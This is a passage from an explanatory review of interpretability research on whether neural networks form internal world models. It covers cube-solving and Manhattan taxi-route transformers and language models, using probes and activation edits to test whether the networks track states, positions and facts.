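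For that cube, Gupta and colleagues made 36,440 such edits. They chose T to be as many moves from solved as S and to share no good next move with it. An edit succeeded if the network's top move was good for T. On both cube sizes, edits succeeded more often in the two groups of networks trained on cube states than in the networks trained only on moves.

Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that state-trained networks depend more on their internal cube. But their probes were also more accurate on those networks, so the edits may have been more precise. Comparing networks only on equally precise edits would help separate the two explanations. Chance could also explain some of the successes, since the smaller cube has only nine possible moves and a network choosing one at random would pick a good move for T at least 11% of the time.

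Training on cube states also improved performance. After the first stage, the experimenters used reinforcement learning, in which a network attempts the same cube several times and receives a reward for each solution. The table shows the share of larger cubes that the networks solved within three moves of the shortest solution, averaged over five training runs. The middle column shows the comparison, which used the same additional cubes for more ordinary training.

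| Training | Half the data | All the data | Half the data, then reinforcement learning on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Cube states first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Both at once | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

Reinforcement learning added about 4 percentage points for the state-trained networks and 2 for the others. Gupta and colleagues then varied only the amount of early training on cube states, across 41 networks for each cube size. The more accurately a probe could read the cube's state from a network, the more that network gained from reinforcement learning. The correlation was 0.80 for the smaller cube and 0.35 for the larger, or 0.94 and 0.84 without the seven networks with the least accurate probes.

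The weak correlation for the larger cube therefore depends heavily on those seven networks. They initially solved few cubes and had more room to improve. On the smaller cube, the corresponding networks solved almost no cubes, so reinforcement learning had few successes to reward.

Because the experimenters controlled the amount of training on cube states, they can attribute the better performance to that training. A better internal representation of the cube may not be the reason, since the same training could also have taught the network other useful skills, such as combining a long series of moves. The correlations also use probe accuracy rather than the success of edits. A more direct test would correct a network's faulty representation of the cube and measure whether the network then solves more cubes.

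## City navigation: a sound internal map and illegal turns

The maze and cube networks received the maze's connections or the cube's colors as input, but a network trained on taxi directions receives no map and has to learn from the routes alone which streets leave each intersection. Vafa and colleagues trained such networks on routes through Manhattan in the 2024 study in which they also tested Othello-GPT. The networks almost always chose legal turns, but street maps rebuilt from their routes contained impossible streets. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) edited the activations of the best of these networks and found that it uses an accurate map but sometimes tracks its position on that map incorrectly.

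### Learning Manhattan from directions

Vafa and colleagues placed the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides from early 2014 on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street links an intersection to a neighboring one in one of eight compass directions. A training sequence contains the origin and destination, then the direction of every move, and ends with a stop token. It doesn't include the intersections along the way or any coordinates.

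They built three collections of routes:

- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million shortest routes between two points.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million routes that are shortest once random delays, like those from traffic, lengthen the streets.
- **Random walks:** 91 million routes that take a random street at every intersection.

A 12-layer transformer learned from the shortest paths, and two 48-layer transformers learned from the noisy shortest paths and the random walks. For origin-destination pairs held out of training, the transformers produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time.

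### A map with impossible streets

To see what map the routes implied, Vafa and colleagues had each network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. An algorithm then traced every route onto an initially empty map, using real streets where possible. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm added a made-up street in that direction, with the endpoint within half a mile that let the rest of the route continue longest.

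The map rebuilt from the random-walk network's routes had streets labeled northwest that led east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. But few of the routes contained illegal turns. Vafa and colleagues counted about 20% of the routes as invalid, and Beckmann and colleagues found in a similar test that 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn. Most of the other invalid routes probably made only legal turns but did not end at the destination.

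Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network with a correct map could produce the strange streets through occasional slips. They took correct routes and, in a fifth of them, changed one move to a random direction. The map rebuilt from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map rebuilt from the network's routes, so the network's errors are not isolated random slips.

This control doesn't rule out a network that has a correct map but loses track of its position. After a single mislabeled move, the rest of the route still fits the true streets, so the algorithm can repair the route by inventing one street. If a network instead continues from the wrong intersection, its later turns may fit a different part of the city, and the algorithm may have to invent several streets.

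### Compression and distinction

Choosing legal turns is a weak test of a map because many states allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full, so with 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

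Longer sequences of moves reveal the difference between states. Suppose column 1 has two free places on board A and three on board B, and every other column has plenty of room. Each single move is legal on both boards, but dropping three consecutive discs into column 1 is legal only on B. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, at least when the list of states has no duplicates.

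For two states, let D be the set of sequences that are legal from one state but not from the other. Let B be the sequences in D that separate the states only at their last move, such as the three discs in column 1. The network has corresponding sets D′ and B′, defined by the sequences it accepts at the 1% threshold used for Othello. Then

distinction recall = |B ∩ D′| / |B|

distinction precision = |B′ ∩ D| / |B′|

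Recall is the share of real differences that the network recognizes, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. The random Connect-4 program accepts every sequence on every board, so its recall is zero.

The compression test uses pairs of routes that lead to the same state, which for a taxi means the same intersection and the same destination. It compares what the network accepts after each route, and the score is the share of pairs for which it finds no difference.

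| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The top-scored turn from each of the three networks was legal nearly 100% of the time. The random-walk network also distinguished different states almost perfectly, but it failed the compression test for half the states.

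As in Othello, a pair fails if there is one disagreement among 30 sampled continuations. If each continuation has 80 moves, all 2,400 moves have to pass. If 0.03% of moves failed, independently of one another, only 49% of pairs would pass. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after the two routes, the random-walk network scored 100%, so its disagreements occur later in the continuations.

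The scores also depend on the probability threshold. With a minimum probability of 0.01% instead of 1%, the random-walk network scored 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for recall. These scores put it much closer to the true map than the main result suggests. Vafa and colleagues still consider their conclusion stable across thresholds because no setting gives perfect scores.

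### Forcing detours

In the taxi detour test, Vafa and colleagues replaced turns with random legal ones or, in the adversarial version, with the legal ones the network rated least likely. They kept the destination reachable. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% random | 10% random | 75% random | 75% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
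| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% | 51% |

The networks trained on shortest paths break down after a few detours, much like the Othello model trained on championship games. The random-walk network handles occasional detours easily and fails often only when most of its turns are replaced. Vafa and colleagues attribute this fragility to an incoherent map, but we cannot tell from the routes alone whether the map is wrong or the network has trouble using it.

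### Teleporting the taxi

To separate these possibilities, Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk network's activations. For each intersection v, they averaged the residual stream over many visits to get c_v, then subtracted the average over all intersections:

u_v = c_v − c̄

The average vector u_v is the feature for intersection v. At layer 18, the nearest of these vectors identified the taxi's current intersection 99.7% of the time on new rides. A linear map also predicted latitude and longitude almost perfectly (R² = 0.988) for intersections it had not been fitted on, although the network never received coordinates. On a network with random weights, R² was about 0.5.

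They then changed the represented position. In each test, two intersections X and T are both one move from the destination D, but in different directions. Suppose D is east of X and north of T. The taxi has just arrived at X, so the network should choose east. The edit replaces X with T in the residual stream at layer 11:

h ← h + αu_T − βu_X

Here h is the residual stream at the latest move, and α and β are both 1.5. If the network now chooses north, it is navigating from T, even though the moves in its input still lead to X.

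| Edit (200 scenes) | Network chooses the move from T to D |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Features of random intersections | 8.0% |
| Features of X and T | 93.0% |

Beckmann and colleagues chose the edit's strength using these same 200 scenes, which may slightly inflate the result. But they also tested all 24,877 suitable scenes. Of the 4,202 intersections they could test, 94.0% passed in more than half of their scenes. The average probability of the correct move rose from 10.0% to 56.9%.

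The correct move depends on both the represented position and the destination, so an edit that only favored one direction would not explain these results. A stricter control would insert another intersection with the same legal moves as T but a different location. If the network still chose north, the edit might have changed only which moves it treats as legal, while some other signal indicated the direction of the destination.

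### Testing the streets

A map also needs connections between intersections. Beckmann and colleagues first checked whether each intersection's feature encodes its legal moves. They applied the network's final output step directly to the intersection's average activations at layer 31 and counted every move with a probability above 1% as legal. The resulting set of moves was exactly right for 99.4% of intersections.

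To test where streets lead in the network's internal map, researchers inserted an intersection's feature, gave the network a legal move and recorded which other intersection's feature grew most. They replaced the rest of the internal state with averages so that the result would not depend on a particular route. Across 8,934 streets, the feature for the correct next intersection grew most in 76.6% of cases and was among the top five in 93.3%.

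The experimenters also trained a linear probe for each of the eight directions to predict the next intersection from the model's activations during ordinary rides. On starting intersections left out of training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% when the answers were shuffled. Part of this accuracy could come from geometry. Because the features encode location, a probe for north might learn to shift the position a block north and pick the nearest intersection, without using any record of the street.

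The insertion test avoids this problem but may miss streets that a network has encoded. In a smaller network that Beckmann and colleagues trained themselves, the test's top-five accuracy fell from 59.3% to 32.2% late in training, even as the probes became more accurate and the network navigated better. They suggest that the network had come to rely on several past positions, while the test supplies only one. They therefore treat success as good evidence of encoded streets and failure as inconclusive.

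The large network also relies on past positions. In rides of about 30 moves, when the experimenters removed position information from all earlier moves, the share of current positions they could decode fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the last six positions restored it to 91.7%. When they removed the features for past directions instead, the share was 99.0%. The network apparently updates a running estimate of the taxi's position rather than recalculating it from the full list of moves.

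### A compass that points to the destination

Knowing the legal turns at an intersection does not tell the network which one to take. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate feature, which they call the goal compass, that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. They sorted ride states into 16 groups by this direction and averaged the activations in each. If θ_b is the direction for group b and μ_b is the group's average, measured from the overall mean, two vectors define the compass:

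v_cos = Σ_b cos(θ_b) μ_b

v_sin = Σ_b sin(θ_b) μ_b

The activation strengths along these two vectors act like coordinates that give a direction. If the two strengths are equal and positive, for example, the direction is 45°. On new rides, this direction differed from the true one by a median of 18.1°.

Setting the compass to a chosen direction made the taxi travel that way. Over 12 moves, its heading again differed from the target by a median of 18.1°. In a separate test, the experimenters removed the compass and let the network generate complete rides.

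| Distance to the destination (moves) | 3–6 | 7–11 | 12–17 | 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rides that arrive, compass intact | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Rides that arrive, compass removed | 68% | 54% | 38% | 23% |
| Legal moves, compass removed | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Removing a random pair of directions had almost no effect on arrival. The compass therefore guides the choice among legal moves, while the intersection features mostly determine which moves are legal. These roles may not be fully separate, because even if 99.5% of moves were legal, about 22% of 50-move rides would include at least one illegal turn.

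Another direction in the network's activations controls how much the taxi wanders. The network learned from random walks, so its routes normally average 3.72 times the shortest length. Pushing the activations along this direction cut that figure to 1.26, while the share of rides that ended at the destination fell only from 94.7% to 88.6%. The wandering therefore largely imitates the training routes, and the network can navigate much more directly than it normally does.

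### How an illegal turn arises

The routes used to rebuild the map have origins and destinations a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 for the training routes, which are random walks and seldom get far from where they start. Beckmann and colleagues call generating these longer routes the stress test. The network still reached the destination on 81% of them.

Its illegal turns cluster in states where the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such states make up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the stress test, where they account for 57.4% of the illegal turns. An error typically develops as follows:

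1. The signal for the taxi's true position weakens. Greater distance from the destination tends to weaken it, as does an unlikely route. More moves normally strengthen it, but after many moves with the destination still far away, it drops sharply.
2. Random activity along other intersections' directions, which Beckmann and colleagues call noise, increases as the ride goes on.
3. Because the features overlap, the signal for the true intersection also partly activates others. With noise added, one of these can become the strongest.
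4. The network favors moves that are legal at the wrong intersection. If the taxi's real intersection has no street in that direction, the turn is illegal.

The overlap comes from superposition. The network represents over 4,500 intersections in a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, and 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variation among their features. The angle between a feature and its nearest neighbor averages 48.1°.

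When the position signal is weak, noise can make a similar intersection outscore the true one. Suppose the true intersection has the direction (1, 0), a similar one has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (w, n), where w is the position signal and n is noise. The true intersection scores w, and the similar one scores 0.6w + 0.8n. With n = 2, the true intersection scores higher when w = 5 (5 to 4.6), but the similar one scores higher when w = 3 (3.4 to 3). At w = 3, an intersection whose direction has no overlap with the true one would need noise greater than 3 along its own direction to outscore it.

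Beckmann and colleagues reproduced the error by editing healthy states. Weakening the position signal and adding noise caused illegal turns in rides that had been on course. In another test, they pushed 400 healthy states toward a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. At the highest strength, the network's top choice became illegal in 48% of cases, and all of these moves were legal at the target intersection. Random pushes of equal strength made the top choice illegal in 12% of cases. The network was applying the correct rules for the wrong place, which an incorrect map would not explain.

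### Four kinds of failure

Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal turns by the state of the position features just before the error. They then removed the noise, left the true position signal in place and measured how much of the probability on illegal turns disappeared.

| Failure | Share | What happens | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | 29% | An intersection with little or no overlap becomes strongest | 63% |
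| Fatal slip | 25% | A partly overlapping intersection becomes strongest | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection stays strongest, but others still promote illegal turns | 90% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A feature that promotes stopping is active and the noise is unusually high | 74% |

Another 6% were unlucky draws, in which the network gave illegal turns a total probability below 0.1% but random sampling picked one anyway. The position signal had a median strength of 244 in fatal slips and 171 in full corruption, compared with 360 in slips that did not lead to an illegal turn.

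The shares alone only weakly support the explanation because the categories are broad enough to cover almost any error. An error counts as a silent slip only if at least one of the most active wrong intersections (up to 13) permits the illegal move. A single random intersection permits it 32% of the time, so at least one of 13 would do so about 99% of the time. The repairs are much better evidence because random edits of equal size removed at most 9% of the illegal probability in the detour test, where the same kinds of failure appeared.

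### Reinforcing the position

The most direct test adds the true intersection's feature at layer 11 after every move. If the map were wrong, a stronger position signal would not stop the network from taking nonexistent streets.

| Test | No edit | Position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
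| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit eliminated about two-thirds of the stress-test rides with illegal turns, but only about a quarter of the failures in the detour test and a third of those in the compression test. Some detour failures are not illegal turns, since the network stopped in the wrong place in about 11% of the unedited rides. The edit also had a fixed strength and acted at only one layer, so a better one might eliminate more failures. Still, Beckmann and colleagues have explained the illegal turns in the stress test more fully than the other failures.

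The experimenters calculated the true position from the moves and supplied it to the network. The result shows that the later layers can use a clear position signal, but the unedited network does not always produce one.

Individual detours don't seem to cause the trouble. Beckmann and colleagues found that the position signal changed about as much after a forced move as after one the network chose. But the least likely legal move usually leads away from the destination, so many detours keep the taxi far from it late in the ride, where the signal is weak.

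The compression score also seems to reflect what happens later in the ride. In all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection. The experimenters then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score fell from 0.983 for destinations up to 4 moves away to 0.167 for those at least 61 moves away, while illegal turns became about 150 times as frequent.

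The score was 0.933 for destinations 12 to 20 moves away and 0.400 for those 46 to 60 moves away. Length alone cannot explain this drop, although longer continuations give the network more chances to fail. The median continuation length rose only from 62 moves to 86.

The compression failures are still real. Even when the same intersection can be decoded after two routes, the complete internal states may differ, and the network still uses information from earlier positions. The turns it accepts later can therefore depend on how the taxi reached the intersection, which would not happen with a perfect street map.

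### Confusing intersections with the same legal turns

Many position errors do no immediate harm because the network gives similar features to intersections with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing (an affordance is an action that a situation permits). They grouped the intersections by legal moves into 104 groups and found that 91% of the features were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. That figure is somewhat inflated because each average includes the feature being tested. For 61% of features, the nearest neighbor belonged to an intersection with exactly the same legal moves.

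Suppose the taxi is at an intersection with streets leading north and east, and the network confuses it with another that has the same options. Whichever move the network chooses will be legal. When the network recovered from a slip, the wrong feature was typically close to the true one, and the two intersections usually had the same legal moves. Information from earlier positions can then correct the estimate before the next moves go wrong.

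In 2025, Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks tend to group boards by their legal next moves, and treated this as a shortcoming. In the taxi network, the same tendency coexists with an accurate map and limits the damage from errors. It probably also makes errors more likely, since intersections are easier to confuse when their features are close together. Measuring the net benefit would require comparing otherwise similar networks that differ in this grouping.

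Protection may not be why the grouping first arose. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk network through 300,000 training steps. By step 1,500, the average activations for 86.8% of intersections already encoded exactly the right legal moves, but only 8.8% of intersections could be identified reliably during rides. Grouping intersections by their legal moves lowers the prediction error early, before the network can tell individual intersections apart. The encoded rules were of little use while the network could not keep track of which intersection it was at, and only 3.3% of stress-test rides at that stage avoided illegal turns.

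### Coherent routes and a usable map

Vafa et al. and Beckmann et al. apply different standards. Vafa et al. say that a network recovers a world if it accepts exactly the sequences that the world allows. The random-walk network fails this standard, and the later findings about its activations don't change that. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model in terms of a network's internal states, and explicitly contrast their definition with behavioral standards like Vafa et al.'s. The teleportation results are strong evidence that the taxi network has a world model in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense.

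The two studies disagree about the cause of the errors. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network is very far from recovering Manhattan's street map. The interventions suggest instead that it has learned the map well but represents the taxi's position unreliably on unfamiliar rides. Reinforcing the position prevented most of the illegal turns in the stress test, which would not have happened if false streets were the main problem.

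But someone who needs directions cares more about the routes than the map behind them. The behavioral tests correctly showed that the network becomes unreliable after many detours, which an accurate internal map does not rule out. Beckmann and colleagues also tested two smaller random-walk networks whose internal maps were about as good as the large network's. On stress-test rides, the intersection that the large network represented most strongly was wrong in 1.52% of steps, compared with 0.56% and 0.24% for the smaller networks.

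The smaller networks come from Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. The first learned only to predict the next token. The second also learned to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next move, which encourages a network to keep a compact summary of its situation. With random detours at 75% of moves, 85% of the first network's routes were valid, compared with 95% of the second's. When Beckmann and colleagues used adversarial detours, the two were nearly equal, at 77.5% and 78.5%. Both had trained for six passes through the data and the large network for only one, so their advantage over it may come from longer training.

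Teoh and colleagues also give a reason not to treat the compression score as a general measure of a network's map. A third network, trained to predict several future tokens jointly, scored 0.32 for compression, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary one, yet it handled random detours slightly better (87% of routes were valid). A high score can mislead too, because two routes can pass the test when the network accepts the same wrong continuations after both. At step 200 of the training run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, the network scored 0.404, although only 1.8% of its rides avoided illegal turns. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) gives more useful evidence because it measures both compression and robustness to detours, and it reports that changes to the training objective improved both on the same Manhattan data.

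### Networks trained on shortest paths

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three original networks. The networks trained on shortest paths have much poorer internal maps.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
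| Next intersection decoded correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Median error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Stress-test rides without an illegal turn | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |

All three networks represent direction, but only the random-walk network also has a good internal map of the city. Representing direction is enough to produce plausible routes between familiar kinds of places, but it is much less useful after a detour.

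These scores are much lower than the 91% accuracy of Vafa and colleagues' probe on the shortest-path network, largely because the methods differ. In a separate comparison on that network, a trained probe identified 92.3% of positions, while the difference-of-means features identified only 53.9%. But the probe's directions were worse for teleportation, succeeding in 20.5% of scenes compared with 35.5% for the difference-of-means directions. The position is therefore easier to decode from this network than the table suggests, but neither kind of direction reliably controls its moves.

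The amount of training does not explain the gap. The noisy-shortest-path network is as large as the random-walk network and processed more tokens in total (8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion), though its training data contained fewer distinct routes. A likely reason is that efficient routes rarely show what to do after a wrong turn, while random walks pass through the same intersections in many different ways.

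Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on small grids. They gave the places new names in every sequence, so a network had to infer each layout from the preceding moves. One network learned to continue random walks, and others learned to write shortest paths given a walk through the grid. They then erased the activations for all past directions at different layers. After erasure at layer 8 or later, the random-walk network still completed loops of 4 to 12 moves perfectly, so by then it had stored the result of those moves elsewhere. The shortest-path networks depended on the past directions through all 12 layers.

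The networks learned different tasks as well as training on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training data. But Baumgartner and colleagues also took a network trained to write shortest paths and trained it further on the same task, now with random walks as the preceding context. It then handled unfamiliar grids better, but still depended on the past directions at every layer.

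## Language models: changing the facts and situations they represent

Researchers could check every turn of the taxi network against a street map, but no complete set of rules determines which sentence may follow another. If a chest in a story has been emptied, a character is unlikely to take an apple out of it in the next sentence, but could if the chest turns out to have a false bottom. Most constraints in text are soft in this way, making a continuation unlikely without forbidding it.

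A language model can hold one fact in several places. The prompt may state it, the weights may store it, and the activations at several tokens may carry copies of it. If an edit changes only one copy, the others may still determine the answer.

Researchers can still score whether the consequences of an edit follow. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of an edit that moves Rome from Italy to France. If the model now names France as Rome's country, the edit may only have raised the score of one word. If the model also places the Colosseum in France, it has connected the edited fact to another one. Some consequences are debatable, such as Cohen and colleagues' expectation that the language spoken in Rome should change too, since a city could change countries and keep its language. An edit is evidence that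 the model enforces a constraint only if the model gives the new answer and also stops producing what the edit has made impossible, as Othello-GPT does when a flipped disc makes a move illegal.

### Emptying a beaker

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested a constraint of this kind in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, using two early language models, BART and T5. In both, an encoder reads the text so far and a decoder writes the continuation. The text lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The models had already learned from ordinary text, and the researchers trained them further to write the next instruction.

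A linear probe predicted each beaker's final contents from T5's activations for the words that described its initial contents. The encoder processes the whole text at once, so the activations for early words can reflect later instructions. The probe was right for 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for guessing that nothing had changed. It got every beaker right in only 14.3% of texts.

For the intervention, the experimenters wrote pairs of texts with the same initial description. One text ended by draining the first beaker completely, and the other by draining the second. They then replaced the first text's activations for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding activations from the second text. The result represents a situation that neither text describes, in which both beakers are empty. The decoder should then not write any instruction to drain, pour or mix the contents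 of either beaker.

| Share of T5's instructions that fit | First beaker empty | Second beaker empty | Both empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text, no edit | 93.0% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
| Second text, no edit | 37.9% | 87.2% | 29.1% |
| First text with the second beaker's activations replaced | 86.8% | 84.5% | 75.4% |

After the edit, the share of instructions that conflicted with the second beaker being empty fell from about 59% to 16%. In BART, the share that were consistent with both beakers being empty rose from 20.4% to 57.7%.

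The edit therefore changed which actions the model treated as possible. But emptying a beaker only removes options, so an edit that discouraged the model from mentioning the second beaker would have scored just as well. The replacement activations came from a text that ends with someone draining that beaker, so they might carry a signal that it has just been used. Karvonen's chess edits provided better evidence here because deleting a piece also made new moves legal. An equivalent test would restore a full beaker that the text has emptied and check whether the model starts describing its use again.

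### Tracking a shuffle

The beaker experiment does not show how a model works out the current state from a series of changes. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied this with a simpler task. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to follow up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and give the order after each one. If the objects start as ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA.

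The models did not replay the rearrangements one at a time. Instead, they combined neighboring rearrangements, then combined the results, which works because

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

Each layer can double the length of the combined stretch, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements (2⁷ = 128).

Some models also used a shortcut based on parity, which is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. With three objects, an even number of swaps can lead only to ABC, BCA or CAB, and an odd number only to the other three orders. Counting the rearrangements that take an odd number of swaps is easy and rules out half of the possible answers.

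To distinguish the two mechanisms, the experimenters changed the first rearrangement in a sequence. They restored the original activations for the opening stretch of the sequence, one layer at a time, and measured how fully the original answer returned. In deeper layers they had to restore a much longer stretch, because the model had already merged the early rearrangements into later positions. In models with the shortcut, restoring part of the sequence in the middle layers recovered everything about the answer except its parity, which those models had already passed on.

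The mechanism affects how a model performs on sequences longer than those in training. Models with the shortcut still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the order right, so their answers could obey the parity rule and still be wrong. Models without the shortcut generally did better on long sequences. Sometimes only the order of the training data determined which mechanism a model learned.

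Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use these mechanisms for situations in ordinary language. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a different mechanism for stories, in which the model numbers the characters, objects and states in order of appearance and links the numbers that belong together. Suppose Ana fills a jug with milk and Ben fills a cup with tea. When asked about Ben's cup, the model would retrieve the number two and use it to retrieve "tea". If this account is right, changing the retrieved number to one should produce "milk". The same edit should work in any story with this structure, whatever the drinks are, whereas replacing the activations for "tea" would change only that drink.

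### Places, directions and days of the week

Models also represent locations that the prompt doesn't describe. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Llama-2 models' activations on their names. They found that the models' spatial representations develop over roughly the first half of the layers. The probes recovered a recognizable map of the world, but probes alone cannot show that the models use it.

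In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and extracted directions for six spatial relations. They then intervened by adding one of these directions to the residual stream at the last token, just before the model answered, and checked whether the model named that relation.

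| Relation added | Above | Below | Left | Right | In front | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 100 cases | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 62% | 5% |

Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but that cannot explain why steering worked much worse for "behind", a single word. The directions themselves may be the cause. In the full activation space at layer 24, the directions for "in front" and "behind" were 84° from being exactly opposite, compared with 15° for "left" and "right".

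The neat geometry the study reports appears mainly after the activations are compressed to a few dimensions. In that compressed space, the sum of the directions for "above" and "left" nearly matches the direction for "above and left". Across four such diagonals, the angle between the summed direction and the actual one averaged 6° in the compressed space and 67° in the full space. The model could still use the compressed part of its activations for spatial reasoning, but most of what distinguishes these sentences is outside that part.

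The steering results show only that the edit can make the model output a particular word. A test for a spatial world model could start with a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup, then edit the cup's position to below the table. If the model has one, it should also place the book below the table, even though the edit didn't target the book.

Moving activations in a straight line can also fail because the model arranges a concept along a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The model's average activations for the seven possible answers formed a loop in calendar order.

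Suppose the days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the center, where no day stands out. The midpoint along the curve lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, at distance 1 from the center. In the experiment, moving along the curve shifted the model's answer through the days in order, while moving in a straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days. Across four tasks, covering days, months, letters and ages, edits along the curve stayed about 2.8 times closer to the model's ordinary output probabilities than straight-line edits did.

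This result supports the advice to keep edits close to natural activations, but it does not test whether the model works out the consequences of a changed fact. The experimenters grouped activations by the correct answer and edited them at layer 28, near the end of the model, so the edit replaces the answer itself. Editing the starting day would test the calculation. The same edit from Monday to Tuesday should change the answer for "four days after Monday" from Friday to Saturday and the answer for "two days after Monday" from Wednesday to Thursday.

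### Replacing Texas with California

Editing an intermediate step avoids this problem, because the model still has to calculate the answer from the edited step. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested such an edit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could produce this answer by identifying the state as Texas and then finding the capital of Texas, or by directly associating Dallas with Austin.

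To find the intermediate steps, the researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers. It approximates their output with 30 million features. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to recognizable concepts. By tracing which features influence which others, the researchers identified groups for "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and the output "Austin", then tested these groups in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers inhibited the "capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

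To swap the state, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas and not Sacramento, so the later layers must have used the injected California features to find the capital. In the unedited model, the researchers also found a shortcut alongside the two-step path from city to state to capital. The swap shows that the two-step path can determine the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

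Features for places other than US states required a stronger injection. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the computation that the prompt started. Since the prompt is about a state, this is one of the few signs of a language model resisting an inserted feature that does not belong. But a stronger edit overcame the resistance, as it would if the signal had simply been too weak. The features for other places might also have a weaker connection to their capitals in any context. Injecting them into a prompt about "the capital of the country containing" a city would help to distinguish between these explanations.

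In the same study, rhyme acted as a soft constraint that did not block an edit. The model completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" by ending the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and another candidate, "habit", were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green". This edit changed the probabilities for the poem's last word when made at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens. Because "green" does not rhyme with "grab it", the result suggests that rhyme influences which words the model plans, but that later layers do not reliably reject a planned word that fails to rhyme.

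These are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also inhibited features by setting them to negative multiples of their original values, which is a stronger change than setting them to zero.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) tested swaps on a larger scale in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Their program grouped features by how they responded to a few related prompts. As a control, they also swapped random groups with the same number of features in each layer.

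| Question | Pairs | Swap succeeded | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

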